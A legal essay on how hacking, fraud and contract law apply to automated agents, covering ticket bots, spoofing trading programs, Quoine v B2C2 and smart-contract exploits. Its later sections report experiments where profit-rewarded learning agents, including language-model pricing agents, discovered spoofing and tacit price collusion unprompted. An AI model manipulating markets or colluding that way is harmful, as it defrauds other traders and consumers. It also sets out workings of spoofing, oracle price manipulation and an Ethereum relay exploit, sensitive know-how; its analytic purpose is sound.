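The CFAA punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. Congress passed it in 1986, when the internet connected about 2,000 computers. The digital rights group EFF, in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), complains that Congress never explained these terms. "Access" could mean getting inside a computer, for example by logging in, or merely sending it a request that it answers. Courts have mostly taken the wider view, under which everyone who opens a web page accesses the website's computer, so whether a visitor commits a crime depends on whether the access was authorized.

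Lawyers tend to picture authorization in one of two ways. The first treats a computer as having a locked gate, and the crime is getting past it, for instance by guessing a password or exploiting a security flaw. The second treats the crime as a broken promise. The owner lets people in on conditions, and anyone who breaks them is there without authorization. This second view would make much more conduct criminal. Someone who lies about her age to join a social network would commit a federal crime, and so would an employee who checks personal email on a work computer against company rules. Website owners would in effect write criminal law by setting their conditions, and they could change it at any time.

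Supporters of the broken-promise view worry about insiders. An employee who downloads a customer list for a rival has abused his employer's trust but has not bypassed any barrier to access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, faced much the same facts in *United States v. Nosal* (2012). It applied the rule of lenity and refused to treat violating rules on use as a computer crime. Trade secret law already covers much of what insiders take, so this ruling leaves a smaller gap in the law than it seems to.

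A letter telling a particular visitor to stay out doesn't fit neatly into either view. Power Ventures ran a website that let users see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who brought in 100 friends, and with its users' consent it spread the offer through their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, then blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched addresses and continued for several weeks.

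In *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), which lawyers usually call *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit held that ignoring an explicit withdrawal of permission violates the CFAA, but that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself. Getting around an IP address block would not be enough either, since a blocked visitor may not notice the block or may think a roommate caused it. Power Ventures had at least arguable permission at first, because Facebook's users had agreed to its access. Facebook's cease-and-desist letter ended that permission and proved that the company knew it had ended, so its access after the letter violated the CFAA.

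The judges explained their ruling by comparing the website to a bank. Suppose a man has a friend's key and her permission to fetch jewelry from her safe deposit box, but he arrives carrying a shotgun, so the bank throws him out and bans him. He can't come back on the friend's permission alone, because he needs the bank's as well. The analogy shows why both permissions might be necessary, but it relies heavily on the shotgun, since a bank may clearly turn away an armed man. Power Ventures looked more like a friend who brings the right key and a stack of flyers for another bank. The bank may still turn him away, but it is much less obvious that he should face a hacking charge if he returns.

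The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in exchange for money, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court reversed his conviction because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It asked whether the gates were "up or down", meaning whether a person may enter that part of a computer at all. As EFF points out, the Court left open whether a written rule can close a gate or only a technical barrier can, so the decision is not a clear victory for the locked-gate view.

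In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the idea to public websites. hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their workforces. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter much like Facebook's. The court held that the CFAA probably did not apply, because a page that anyone can read without logging in has no gate to close. The court kept the *Power Ventures* rule for sites that are not fully public. hiQ eventually lost, because a lower court found it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

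Breaking the promise therefore had legal consequences, but not under hacking law. Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* (2026) argues that such disputes belong outside hacking law, because website owners want to protect property and contract interests that courts understood long before the CFAA. That argument seems persuasive for public pages. It matters less for the wholesaler, whose agent used someone else's password to get past a real access barrier, so only the CFAA's intent requirement protects the company.

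### Is a CAPTCHA a gate?

A criminal case over ticket bots tested the distinction between bypassing a technical barrier and breaking a website's terms. Ticket sellers limit how many seats each customer may buy. To keep programs out, they use a CAPTCHA, a test of distorted letters that people can read but most programs of the time could not. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), four men connected with a company called Wiseguy Tickets acquired and resold more than 1.5 million tickets. Programmers in Bulgaria helped them build a network of computers that posed as individual customers and solved the tests faster than any human. For one Bruce Springsteen concert at Giants Stadium in July 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

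Prosecutors charged wire fraud and, against three of the men, violations of the CFAA. They argued that beating a CAPTCHA is hacking because it defeats a technical barrier rather than just breaking a rule on a web page. The defendants answered that the barriers only enforced Ticketmaster's terms of use, so the government was prosecuting a breach of contract. EFF supported them, warning that websites could use criminal law to enforce their own terms and obstruct competitors.

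The prosecutors also had to say what "information" the men had obtained, because the CFAA provision they relied on requires that a defendant obtain some. They pointed to a map of the best available seats that the bots had assembled. The defense replied that the men had obtained tickets, and that anybody could look up the seats. As with the forged "instrument" in the Prestel case, the prosecution had to find an object to satisfy the statute, although that object had little to do with why people thought the conduct was wrong.

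In October 2010 Judge Katharine Hayden refused to dismiss the charges in *United States v. Lowson*. The indictment alleged that the defendants had evaded technical barriers as well as broken websites' terms, and she wanted to hear evidence on whether the two were distinct. She never ruled on that, because the case ended in plea deals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Joel Stevenson* allowed Wiseguy Tickets' chief American programmer to plead guilty to obtaining information through unauthorized access. The two owners, Kenneth Lowson and Kristofer Kirsch, got probation and 300 hours of community service each, and Lowson had to forfeit more than $1.2 million, as TicketNews reported in *Probation for defendants in Wiseguy Tickets computer hacking case*. Lowson's lawyer said, fairly, that the case "straddled the line between civil and criminal".

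A CAPTCHA resembles a lock in that a program has to defeat it to get in, but unlike a lock, it lets in anyone willing to type a few letters. The Wiseguy defendants could have bought tickets by hand, up to the limit. The test restricted how they could buy, which makes it look more like a condition of entry than a gate. The argument that getting past a CAPTCHA is hacking is strongest when someone writes special code to defeat it. An AI agent that can read distorted letters may pass the test in the ordinary course of a task, without anyone having set out to defeat it.

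Congress removed the need to decide whether a CAPTCHA is like a gate, but only for ticket sales. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits bypassing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchasing limits. It also covers people who resell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the bypassing, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the act, and violators face civil penalties, not prison.

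The BOTS Act has rarely been enforced. The FTC brought its first cases in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers could not pay that much and the FTC settled for $3.7 million. It did not sue again until August 2025, when it accused a Maryland broker of using thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to exceed purchase limits. A month later it sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them of knowingly profiting from brokers who broke the limits. The FTC therefore brought only five cases in the nine years to the end of 2025. Courts did not have to resolve a hard question because the statute was precise, but with so few cases, brokers had little reason to fear it.

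### The bot's user or its maker

Wiseguy both developed and operated its bots. Ticketmaster sued RMG Technologies, which supplied software to ticket brokers. The brokers chose which tickets to look for. One broker ordered about 24,000 tickets over several years, and another made more than 600,000 requests in a single day.

In *Ticketmaster L.L.C. v. RMG Technologies, Inc.* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected RMG's argument that, because a person had to operate its software, the software was just a browser like Internet Explorer. The judge found that although a person might set the program up, it then sent several requests a second on its own. RMG's advertising promised "stealth technology" so that customers would "never get blocked by Ticketmaster". The court also rejected the RMG president's claim that he could only guess what Ticketmaster meant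 by banning "automated devices", since every computer program is automated to some degree, and RMG's argument that any order should be directed at the people using the software.

The judge found RMG likely to be liable for copyright infringement in two ways. First, RMG had probably infringed Ticketmaster's copyright itself. Opening a web page puts a copy of it in the visitor's computer, and Ticketmaster's terms allowed such copies only for personal use and without bots, so copying in breach of those terms was infringement. RMG must have visited the site to build and test its software. Second, RMG was likely liable for the brokers' infringement, because it had designed and marketed the software for that purpose. Ticketmaster's CFAA claim could not support the order, because the company had not shown that RMG caused it $5,000 of harm.

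RMG later lost by default, so no court fully tested these theories at trial. The judgment was for $18.2 million, according to the law firm Proskauer. Ticketmaster has also pursued users. In *Ticketmaster v. Prestige* (2018), it sued a group of resellers for allegedly using bots to buy tickets in bulk. Individuals within a company can also be personally liable. The Ninth Circuit held in *Power Ventures* that chief executive Steven Vachani was liable because the promotion was his idea and he had directed it.

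RMG's browser argument fared better in 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held that the user of an AI shopping agent, not its developer, "accesses" a website under the CFAA. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether Ticketmaster would now have to sue RMG's customers instead. It might under the CFAA, but the copyright theories against RMG could survive because they do not depend on who accessed the site in that sense.

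They would be of little use against the developer of the wholesaler's agent. The developer never visited the competitor's website, and it sold a general office tool without promising to get anyone past a login page. The case against RMG was easy to make because RMG had advertised what its software was for.

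## Trading algorithms: whose intention is in the code?

RMG's advertisements made the purpose of its ticket software clear. Market manipulators don't advertise their purpose, so American prosecutors have looked for it in the rules of a trader's software and in what he told the programmer who wrote them. This works when a person chose the rules, but some newer trading programs learn their own rules by trial and error. In experiments, such programs have learned to manipulate markets without being told to.

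### Orders that nobody means to fill

Traders on an electronic exchange send in orders to buy or sell at a stated price. The exchange keeps the unfilled orders in an order book that other traders can see, and at each price it usually fills the earliest order first. Suppose a trader wants to buy five corn futures, which are contracts to buy corn later at a price fixed now. The order book changes like this:

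| Price per bushel | Contracts waiting at first | After the trader's orders |
|---|---|---|
| $3.07 | 20 to sell | 120 to sell |
| $3.06 | 15 to sell | 115 to sell |
| $3.04 | 15 to buy | 20 to buy |
| $3.03 | 20 to buy | 20 to buy |

Suppose a trader wants to buy five corn contracts. She could pay $3.06 a bushel at once, but she would rather pay $3.04, so she joins the buyers waiting at that price. Then she places two orders to sell 100 contracts each, at $3.07 and $3.06. Before she placed any orders, 35 contracts were waiting on each side. Now 235 are for sale and buyers want only 40. Other traders conclude that the price is about to fall, and some hurry to sell at $3.04. Once they have sold 20 contracts, she has her five, and she cancels both large orders. Each contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the trick has saved her $500. She can then reverse it to sell at a higher price.

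The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned spoofing, which it defines as placing an order to buy or sell "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone fills it. Congress made the offense depend on the trader's intent when placing the order because cancellation alone doesn't identify a spoofer. Fast traders cancel nearly all their orders, about 98 percent by one defendant's figure. The ban also covers conduct that is "of the character of" spoofing, which seems to let courts reason by analogy, much as Danish law does.

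### What Coscia asked for

Michael Coscia, the founder of Panther Energy Trading, commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, he offered five contracts at 32755 in the exchange's price units, which was above the market. He then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and his five contracts sold. Next he reversed the process, bidding for five contracts at 32750 and offering 184 at slightly higher prices. He bought his five and canceled the large sell orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained him the smallest possible price step on five contracts. He repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

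In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. His was the first conviction under the new anti-spoofing provision, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction in *United States of America v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

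The main dispute was over what Coscia had intended. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs canceled a large order in any of three situations:

- a set time had passed, usually some milliseconds
- another trader had filled part of the large order
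- the small order on the other side had been completely filled.

The first rule has innocent uses, since a price can become outdated within milliseconds. The second is much harder to explain, because someone who wants to sell 50 contracts doesn't normally withdraw the offer after a buyer takes the first three. Coscia didn't give his small orders similar rules. When the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked him why, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

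His trading record matched the design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36 percent of his small orders and 0.08 percent of his large ones. Fewer than 1 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The Seventh Circuit thought that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the jury could easily infer from all of it that he intended to cancel the large orders.

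Coscia's decoys worked largely on other firms' programs. Under the old rule that nobody can deceive a machine, that might have been a defense to fraud. But the spoofing provision does not require a deceived victim, and the people behind the programs had lost money. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds.

Coscia also argued that the law was too vague to give fair warning. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to what the trade commonly called by that name. Coscia said the trade had no settled definition. The CFTC had not issued a rule defining the term. The court answered that the statute defined it in the parenthesis after the word. Coscia then objected that prosecutors could pick out almost any fast trader, since they all cancel most of their orders. The court replied that prosecutors must prove the trader already intended to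 cancel the order when placing it, which excludes ordinary traders. A trader who places a stop-loss order, for example, wants it filled if the price reaches a certain level. The court said Coscia never wanted his large orders filled.

The judges' answer about fair warning is convincing. They relied on the definition in parentheses, so they did not need the looser words "of the character of" and could uphold the conviction without an analogy. Their distinction between traders who cancel under some conditions and traders who always mean to cancel is less convincing. Anyone quick enough could have filled Coscia's large orders, and his lawyers pointed to thousands of completed trades. If his programs had canceled orders after half a second but left partly filled ones open, the case would have been much closer.

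### The programmer on trial

Park had written a decoy on request, yet prosecutors used him as a witness. In 2018 they charged someone other than a trader with spoofing for the first time, according to Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm that followed the trial. The defendant was Jitesh Thakkar, whose Chicago company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote software for professional traders. He had served on a CFTC subcommittee on automated trading.

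Thakkar's client, Navinder Sarao, traded from his home in west London. Sarao was notorious for his alleged part in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but Thakkar began working for him more than a year later. A spoofer's main risk is that somebody accepts the large order before she can cancel it. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Jitesh Thakkar* (2018), describes a "back of book" function that reduced this risk by keeping Sarao's order last in line. Whenever another trader placed a sizable order at the same price, the program changed the size of Sarao's order by one contract. An increase sent the order to the back, so buyers would reach everyone else's first.

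The emails look bad for Thakkar. In October 2011 Sarao told him that an earlier version had adjusted the order every time a new order arrived, and that this had "started to look a little strange". He asked for a version that reacted only to bigger orders. A consulting agreement that Thakkar sent in January 2012 recorded that Sarao "doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders, meaning he did not want anyone to fill them. Prosecutors said Sarao made over $1 million with the function. Thakkar received at least $24,200.

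Prosecutors charged Thakkar with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, on the theory that he had aided Sarao. The defense stressed that Thakkar had passed the specifications to his staff, had never met Sarao and took no share of the profits. It also said that the program had lawful uses, such as imitating a type of order that some exchanges did not offer. Although Sarao had pleaded guilty and testified for the government, Judge Robert Gettleman acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy midway through the trial in April 2019, because the government had not shown that the two men agreed to spoof.

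The judge called the case "thin" but let the jury decide the other two counts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*. He had already refused to tell the jurors they could treat deliberate blindness as knowledge. They split ten to two for acquittal, and he declared a mistrial. Two weeks later the government asked him to dismiss the case, and he did. By then the government had won only one of three spoofing trials, Coscia's, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

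Thakkar's lawyer compared him to a salesman whose phone a customer later uses in a drug deal. But a phone seller sells everyone the same phone and doesn't hear about the calls, while Thakkar's company built a function for one customer who had explained what it should do. Thakkar was more like a mechanic who builds a hidden compartment into a customer's car. The mechanic may well suspect drugs, but some people hide jewelry, so a jury must decide what he actually knew. The judge's refusal to give a willful-blindness instruction therefore mattered, because it removed the prosecution's best answer to a programmer who had asked no questions.

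The CFTC had also brought a civil case. In August 2020 it agreed to drop its claims against Thakkar personally, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020). His company, Edge, accepted a court order that barred it for two years from programming for traders in the markets the CFTC regulates and required it to pay $72,600, three times its fee. The order included a finding that Edge knew what Sarao planned. But Edge had settled, so no court had tested the claim. The CFTC therefore went too far in *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020) when it presented the order as establishing that companies can be liable for aiding spoofing.

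A toolmaker's risk of criminal liability therefore seems modest, though one hung jury is weak evidence and two jurors wanted to convict. The civil risk is greater. Both risks depend on how much the maker learns about a particular customer's plans. A developer that sells the same trading agent to thousands of firms learns very little about any of them, so it is closer to the phone seller than Thakkar was.

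### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Civil courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when programs deal with each other. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program placed about 98 percent of the orders that kept trading going there. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days, the order book for trading ether against bitcoin emptied.

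Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders left, Quoine's system calculated that they might be unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had run out of prices to work from and was using its default price of ten bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

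In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. Under this doctrine, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a basic term and the other side knew it. A judge can also set it aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over, so four of the five judges of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the programmer, B2C2's director Maxime Boonen. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from that. His later knowledge counted too, so B2C2 could have lost if he had noticed the order book emptying on April 18 and left the program running to exploit it.

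Boonen explained that his program needed some price to start its calculations from, even when the order book was empty, and that a high one protected B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had first set a much higher number, then 50, then 10. The trial judge found this opportunistic but not sinister, and believed that Boonen had never thought anyone was really likely to accept the price. So B2C2 won on the contract. The majority also thought that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work, and had made no mistake about the price. The rule about programmers was therefore a second reason for the result.

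Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords." At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He saw at once, as any trader would have, that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance thought this should decide the case. Mance would have undone the trades if a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought a fundamental error was the only possible explanation. Without this test, Quoine would have to show that Boonen had foreseen the mistake months earlier.

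The majority found it artificial to imagine a human watching trades that both sides had chosen to leave to machines. The parties could have bargained for a right to review the trades but had not. This argument has some force against Quoine, which had caused the breakdown and had stated in its own terms that filled orders were irreversible. But Mance's test seems better as a general rule for undoing windfalls, because the winner loses only what he never expected to get. Mance would also have applied it only where no innocent third party had acquired rights in the meantime.

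Mance's test would not work in a criminal court. He pointed out that criminal law also judges dishonesty by an objective standard, but courts apply that standard to facts the defendant actually knew. His own test depends on what Boonen would have known if he had been awake and watching. A court can take back a windfall on the basis of such hypothetical knowledge, but it should not send anyone to prison for it. The majority's rule is closer to mens rea because it depends on what a real person knew before the trade.

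### Beating the broker's robot

Boonen's program profited from another system's failure by accident, but two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did so on purpose. Each separately worked out how the trading algorithm of Timber Hill, part of the American company Interactive Brokers, responded to certain trades in rarely traded shares. Information Age reported that Larsen told a newspaper he had needed to trade against it only a few times to see the pattern. If an algorithm raises its price after every purchase, however small, a trader can make a few small purchases and then sell it a larger number of shares at the higher price.

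A court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them fines and suspended prison sentences. In 2012 Norway's Supreme Court cleared them by three votes to two. It found that they had acted with full transparency, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing* reports that two expert witnesses had called the men's methods common market practice.

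Coscia also set out to provoke other people's algorithms, but with orders he didn't want filled. The Norwegians moved the price with real trades, and they risked being left with the shares if the algorithm did not react as they expected. Timber Hill had also chosen how its program would respond and could change it. Still, the narrow vote is understandable, because a purchase made only to push up the price misleads other traders about demand, much as a spoofer's order does. If spoofing is wrong because of its purpose, it is not obvious why completing the trade should excuse such a purchase.

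### Programs that find the trick themselves

The majority in *Quoine* limited its rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It took this to mean that the program does only what its programmer told it to do. That was true of B2C2's software, but it isn't true of every deterministic program. A neural network's behavior depends on many numbers adjusted during training. Once trained, it can be deterministic even though nobody chose the rule by which it trades and perhaps nobody can state it. Looking to Boonen made sense because he had picked the price of ten bitcoin and could explain why. A court that extends the rule to learning systems should check whether someone made such a choice and can explain it, not just whether the system is deterministic.

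The trial judge in *Quoine* had refused to treat B2C2's software as a legal agent with knowledge of its own, because such programs "do and only do what they have been programmed to do" (Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2019). He expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. In a 2018 patent case, which SCL's *Explainable machine learning* quotes, the UK Supreme Court said that courts know how to find the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt "do the same for robots". But a corporation's governing mind belongs to a human being, whom lawyers can question in court.

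Experiments suggest that courts will need an answer. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), the computer scientist David Byrd put a trading agent into a simulated stock market. The agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Its only reward was profit, and it discovered that spoofing was its most profitable strategy, though nobody had told it about spoofing. Byrd had already trained a second program to recognize spoofing, using an agent he had written to spoof. When he used this program to lower the learning agent's reward for spoofing, the agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

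Other researchers have found collusion between programs that could not communicate. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both prices went back up over the following rounds.

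*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies the problem in simulated financial markets. Each speculator was a program with private information about an asset's value. Competition should have led the programs to trade aggressively on that information, which would have moved the price toward the true value and reduced their profits. Instead they learned to hold back, and they earned more than competitors should. In some markets they learned something like a threat, trading aggressively for a while after a price movement that suggested one of them had stopped holding back. In others they learned no threat, but gave up on aggressive trades too early because some had lost money by bad luck. When all the programs made this same error, the outcome resembled that of a cartel.

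These were all simulations, and real markets are noisier and have many more participants. The simulations still show that an instruction to make money can be enough to produce the conduct.

Suppose a firm used Byrd's learning agent on a real exchange and rewarded it only for profit. The trading records might look much like Coscia's, with small orders filled and large ones canceled. But there would be no programmer to testify that the firm had asked for a decoy, and no line of code that withdrew a large order when somebody accepted part of it, as there were in Coscia's case. Jurors could infer Coscia's intent from the pattern of cancellations because he had ordered the programs that produced it, whereas the firm would have asked only for profit, which is also the goal of lawful trading programs.

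An article on Mondaq reaches a similar conclusion with a hypothetical. A small firm tells its trading agent to obey securities law, but the agent's training material includes a pre-2010 version of the U.S. Code, so the agent concludes that spoofing is legal. The article argues that nobody at the firm acted knowingly and that the firm was negligent at worst, which is not enough for a conviction. The example doesn't need the outdated statute, since Byrd's agent learned to spoof without any view on whether spoofing was legal.

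Collusion is even harder to fit into existing offenses, because American price-fixing law prohibits agreements. Judge Gettleman could not find an agreement between two men who had exchanged emails about the software for years. The programs in these experiments exchanged no messages, and where they had merely made the same error, nothing even resembled an agreement.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine the system itself, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. The aim is to trace responsibility back to people without treating the AI as a legal person. The first proxy would help little in these cases, since every trading agent pursues profit. The third is more useful. Byrd showed that a developer can train an agent away from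 spoofing, so a court could reasonably ask whether a firm had tried. But not trying would show carelessness, rather than the intent that the spoofing provision requires.

Agents built on language models may leave better evidence because they produce text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had such agents set prices in a simulated market, instructing them to seek long-run profit without mentioning collusion. The agents quickly reached high prices, and their written plans showed that they were concerned with avoiding price wars. A prosecutor could read such a plan to a jury, and it might sound much like Park's testimony about the decoy. But because the program wrote the plan, it could help prove what someone at the firm knew only if that person had read it.

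The firm's position changes once somebody reads the plans or the cancellation records. The majority in *Quoine* would take into account what the person running a program learns before a trade, and a criminal court could reason similarly without any analogy. A manager who knows that the agent places large orders only to cancel them, and restarts it the next morning, can hardly deny that she means those orders to be canceled. She could be convicted of spoofing from that morning on, but not for what the agent did before she knew.

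## Smart contracts: is it fraud to do what the code allows?

Quoine could cancel B2C2's trades the next day because it kept its customers' accounts itself. On a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers hold in identical copies, no single company can normally reverse a payment. People can also store programs there. A smart contract is such a program, and it takes in and pays out money according to its code. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, compared it to a vending machine. A loan might go like this:

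1. A programmer puts a lending program on the blockchain, where anyone can read it and use it.
2. Lenders deposit money in it.
3. A borrower deposits tokens worth $150 as collateral and asks for $100.
4. The program looks up the token's price through an oracle, a feed of prices from outside exchanges, and checks that the collateral is large enough.
5. The program pays out $100, and every computer that keeps the ledger records the payment.

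The lenders agreed to these terms when they deposited their money, and nobody asks them to approve each loan. Someone can stop a loan only if the programmer kept a way to change or pause the program. A borrower who finds a sequence of steps that drains the program's funds has misled no loan officer, and the program has run as written. American prosecutors have charged such people with fraud anyway. They have also charged a programmer whose smart contracts were useful to criminals.

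### The Mango Markets loan

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million of other users' cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. He first put about $5 million into each of two accounts. One account then sold the other roughly 480 million "perpetuals" on MNGO, Mango's own token, at about four cents each. A perpetual is an open-ended bet on a token's price. For every cent the price rises, the seller owes the buyer a cent per contract. Eisenberg held both sides of the bet, so the trade alone gained him nothing.

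Next he bought MNGO on the outside exchanges that supplied Mango's oracle with prices. Few people traded the token, so his purchases drove its price up more than tenfold in about half an hour. Every ten-cent rise added about $48 million to the buying account on paper. The selling account lost just as much, but he had put only $5 million into it and could abandon it. Mango's program counted the paper gain as collateral, so he could borrow against it and withdraw the money. Once he stopped buying, the price fell and the collateral was worth very little.

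Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. He returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders voted to approve. In 2024 a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three convictions in May 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, as Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could retry him on those counts. The judge acquitted Eisenberg on the wire fraud count.

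Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could affect the victim's decision. Prosecutors said Eisenberg made one when he pressed a button marked "borrow" without intending to repay. Judge Subramanian found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. Mango had no terms of service, and the button could just as well have read "access collateral". Prosecutors also said Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform had measured the collateral's actual value, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented it.

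The argument about the button is stronger than it looks. Borrowers are supposed to repay, but a loan against collateral can work like a pawnshop's. Someone who pawns a watch and never comes back has broken no promise, since the pawnbroker keeps the watch. Eisenberg, however, had pushed up the price of his collateral by buying on exchanges whose prices Mango followed. This is market manipulation, and the commodities counts covered it. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not consider Mango's design relevant to what Eisenberg did on other exchanges. So the ruling protected him less than his supporters hoped, and those counts, if retried in the right district, would fit his conduct better than wire fraud did.

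Prosecutors appealed the acquittal and filed their brief on December 22, 2025. They argued that "borrow" plainly implies repayment and that the judge had ignored Mango's user guide, which told borrowers that they had to pay interest and keep their account's "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. The guide is their best evidence, although a reader might take the Health Ratio requirement as a warning about when the program would seize the collateral. Prosecutors also argued that fraud does not require a written contract, which is surely right, since people often commit fraud with spoken promises.

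### Twelve seconds on Ethereum

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at MIT, took money from other people's trading bots. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, computers called validators take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Traders can profit from the order of transactions within a block. Suppose a user is about to buy a rarely traded token. A "sandwich" bot buys the token just before her, which raises the price she pays, then sells at a profit just after her purchase pushes the price up further.

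Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to have specialists order the transactions. A go-between called a relay holds the finished block and shows the validator only a summary, called a header. The relay reveals the block's contents only after the validator signs the header, which keeps the validator from rearranging the bots' trades for its own benefit.

In April 2023 the brothers got around that protection. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how they placed eight bait transactions and the bots bought tokens ahead of them as usual. When the brothers' validator had its turn, it signed a header with only zeros in two important fields. The relay did not check those fields and handed over the block's contents. The brothers kept the bots' purchases in the block but swapped in their own transactions, so the bots could not sell at a profit.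 Prosecutors showed the jury one example in which a bot had paid $2.3 million for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25. The brothers gained about $25 million.

Prosecutors had to find a false statement here too. They argued that by posing as legitimate MEV-Boost validators, the brothers had implicitly told everyone that they would follow the rules. Lawyers called this the "honest validator" theory. The term comes from Ethereum's technical documents, where an honest validator is one that follows the protocol. Engineers designed the network on the assumption that some validators won't, and a validator that signs conflicting blocks loses part of its deposit. The theory therefore treated an engineering term as a promise to other users, which would have been more convincing if the brothers had agreed to a code of conduct.

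Both sides tried to explain all this to the jury by analogy. Unchained's *Mistrial Declared After MEV Brothers Accused of $25 Million Exploit* reports that the defense compared the scheme to "stealing a base in baseball". In closing, a prosecutor said that JetBlue passengers pay a penalty for an overweight bag but don't go to jail. The prosecutor may have meant that Ethereum's own penalties do not replace the criminal law, but Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy* calls it unclear whether JetBlue was supposed to represent Ethereum.

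The baseball analogy is clearer, but it favors the brothers too much, because stealing bases is in the rulebook and every pitcher expects it. The scheme was more like exploiting a sealed-bid auction in which the clerk shows the other bids to anyone who hands in a signed form and doesn't notice when part of the form is blank. A bidder who exploits this hasn't really deceived the clerk, but he knows he is reading bids that the auction was set up to keep from him.

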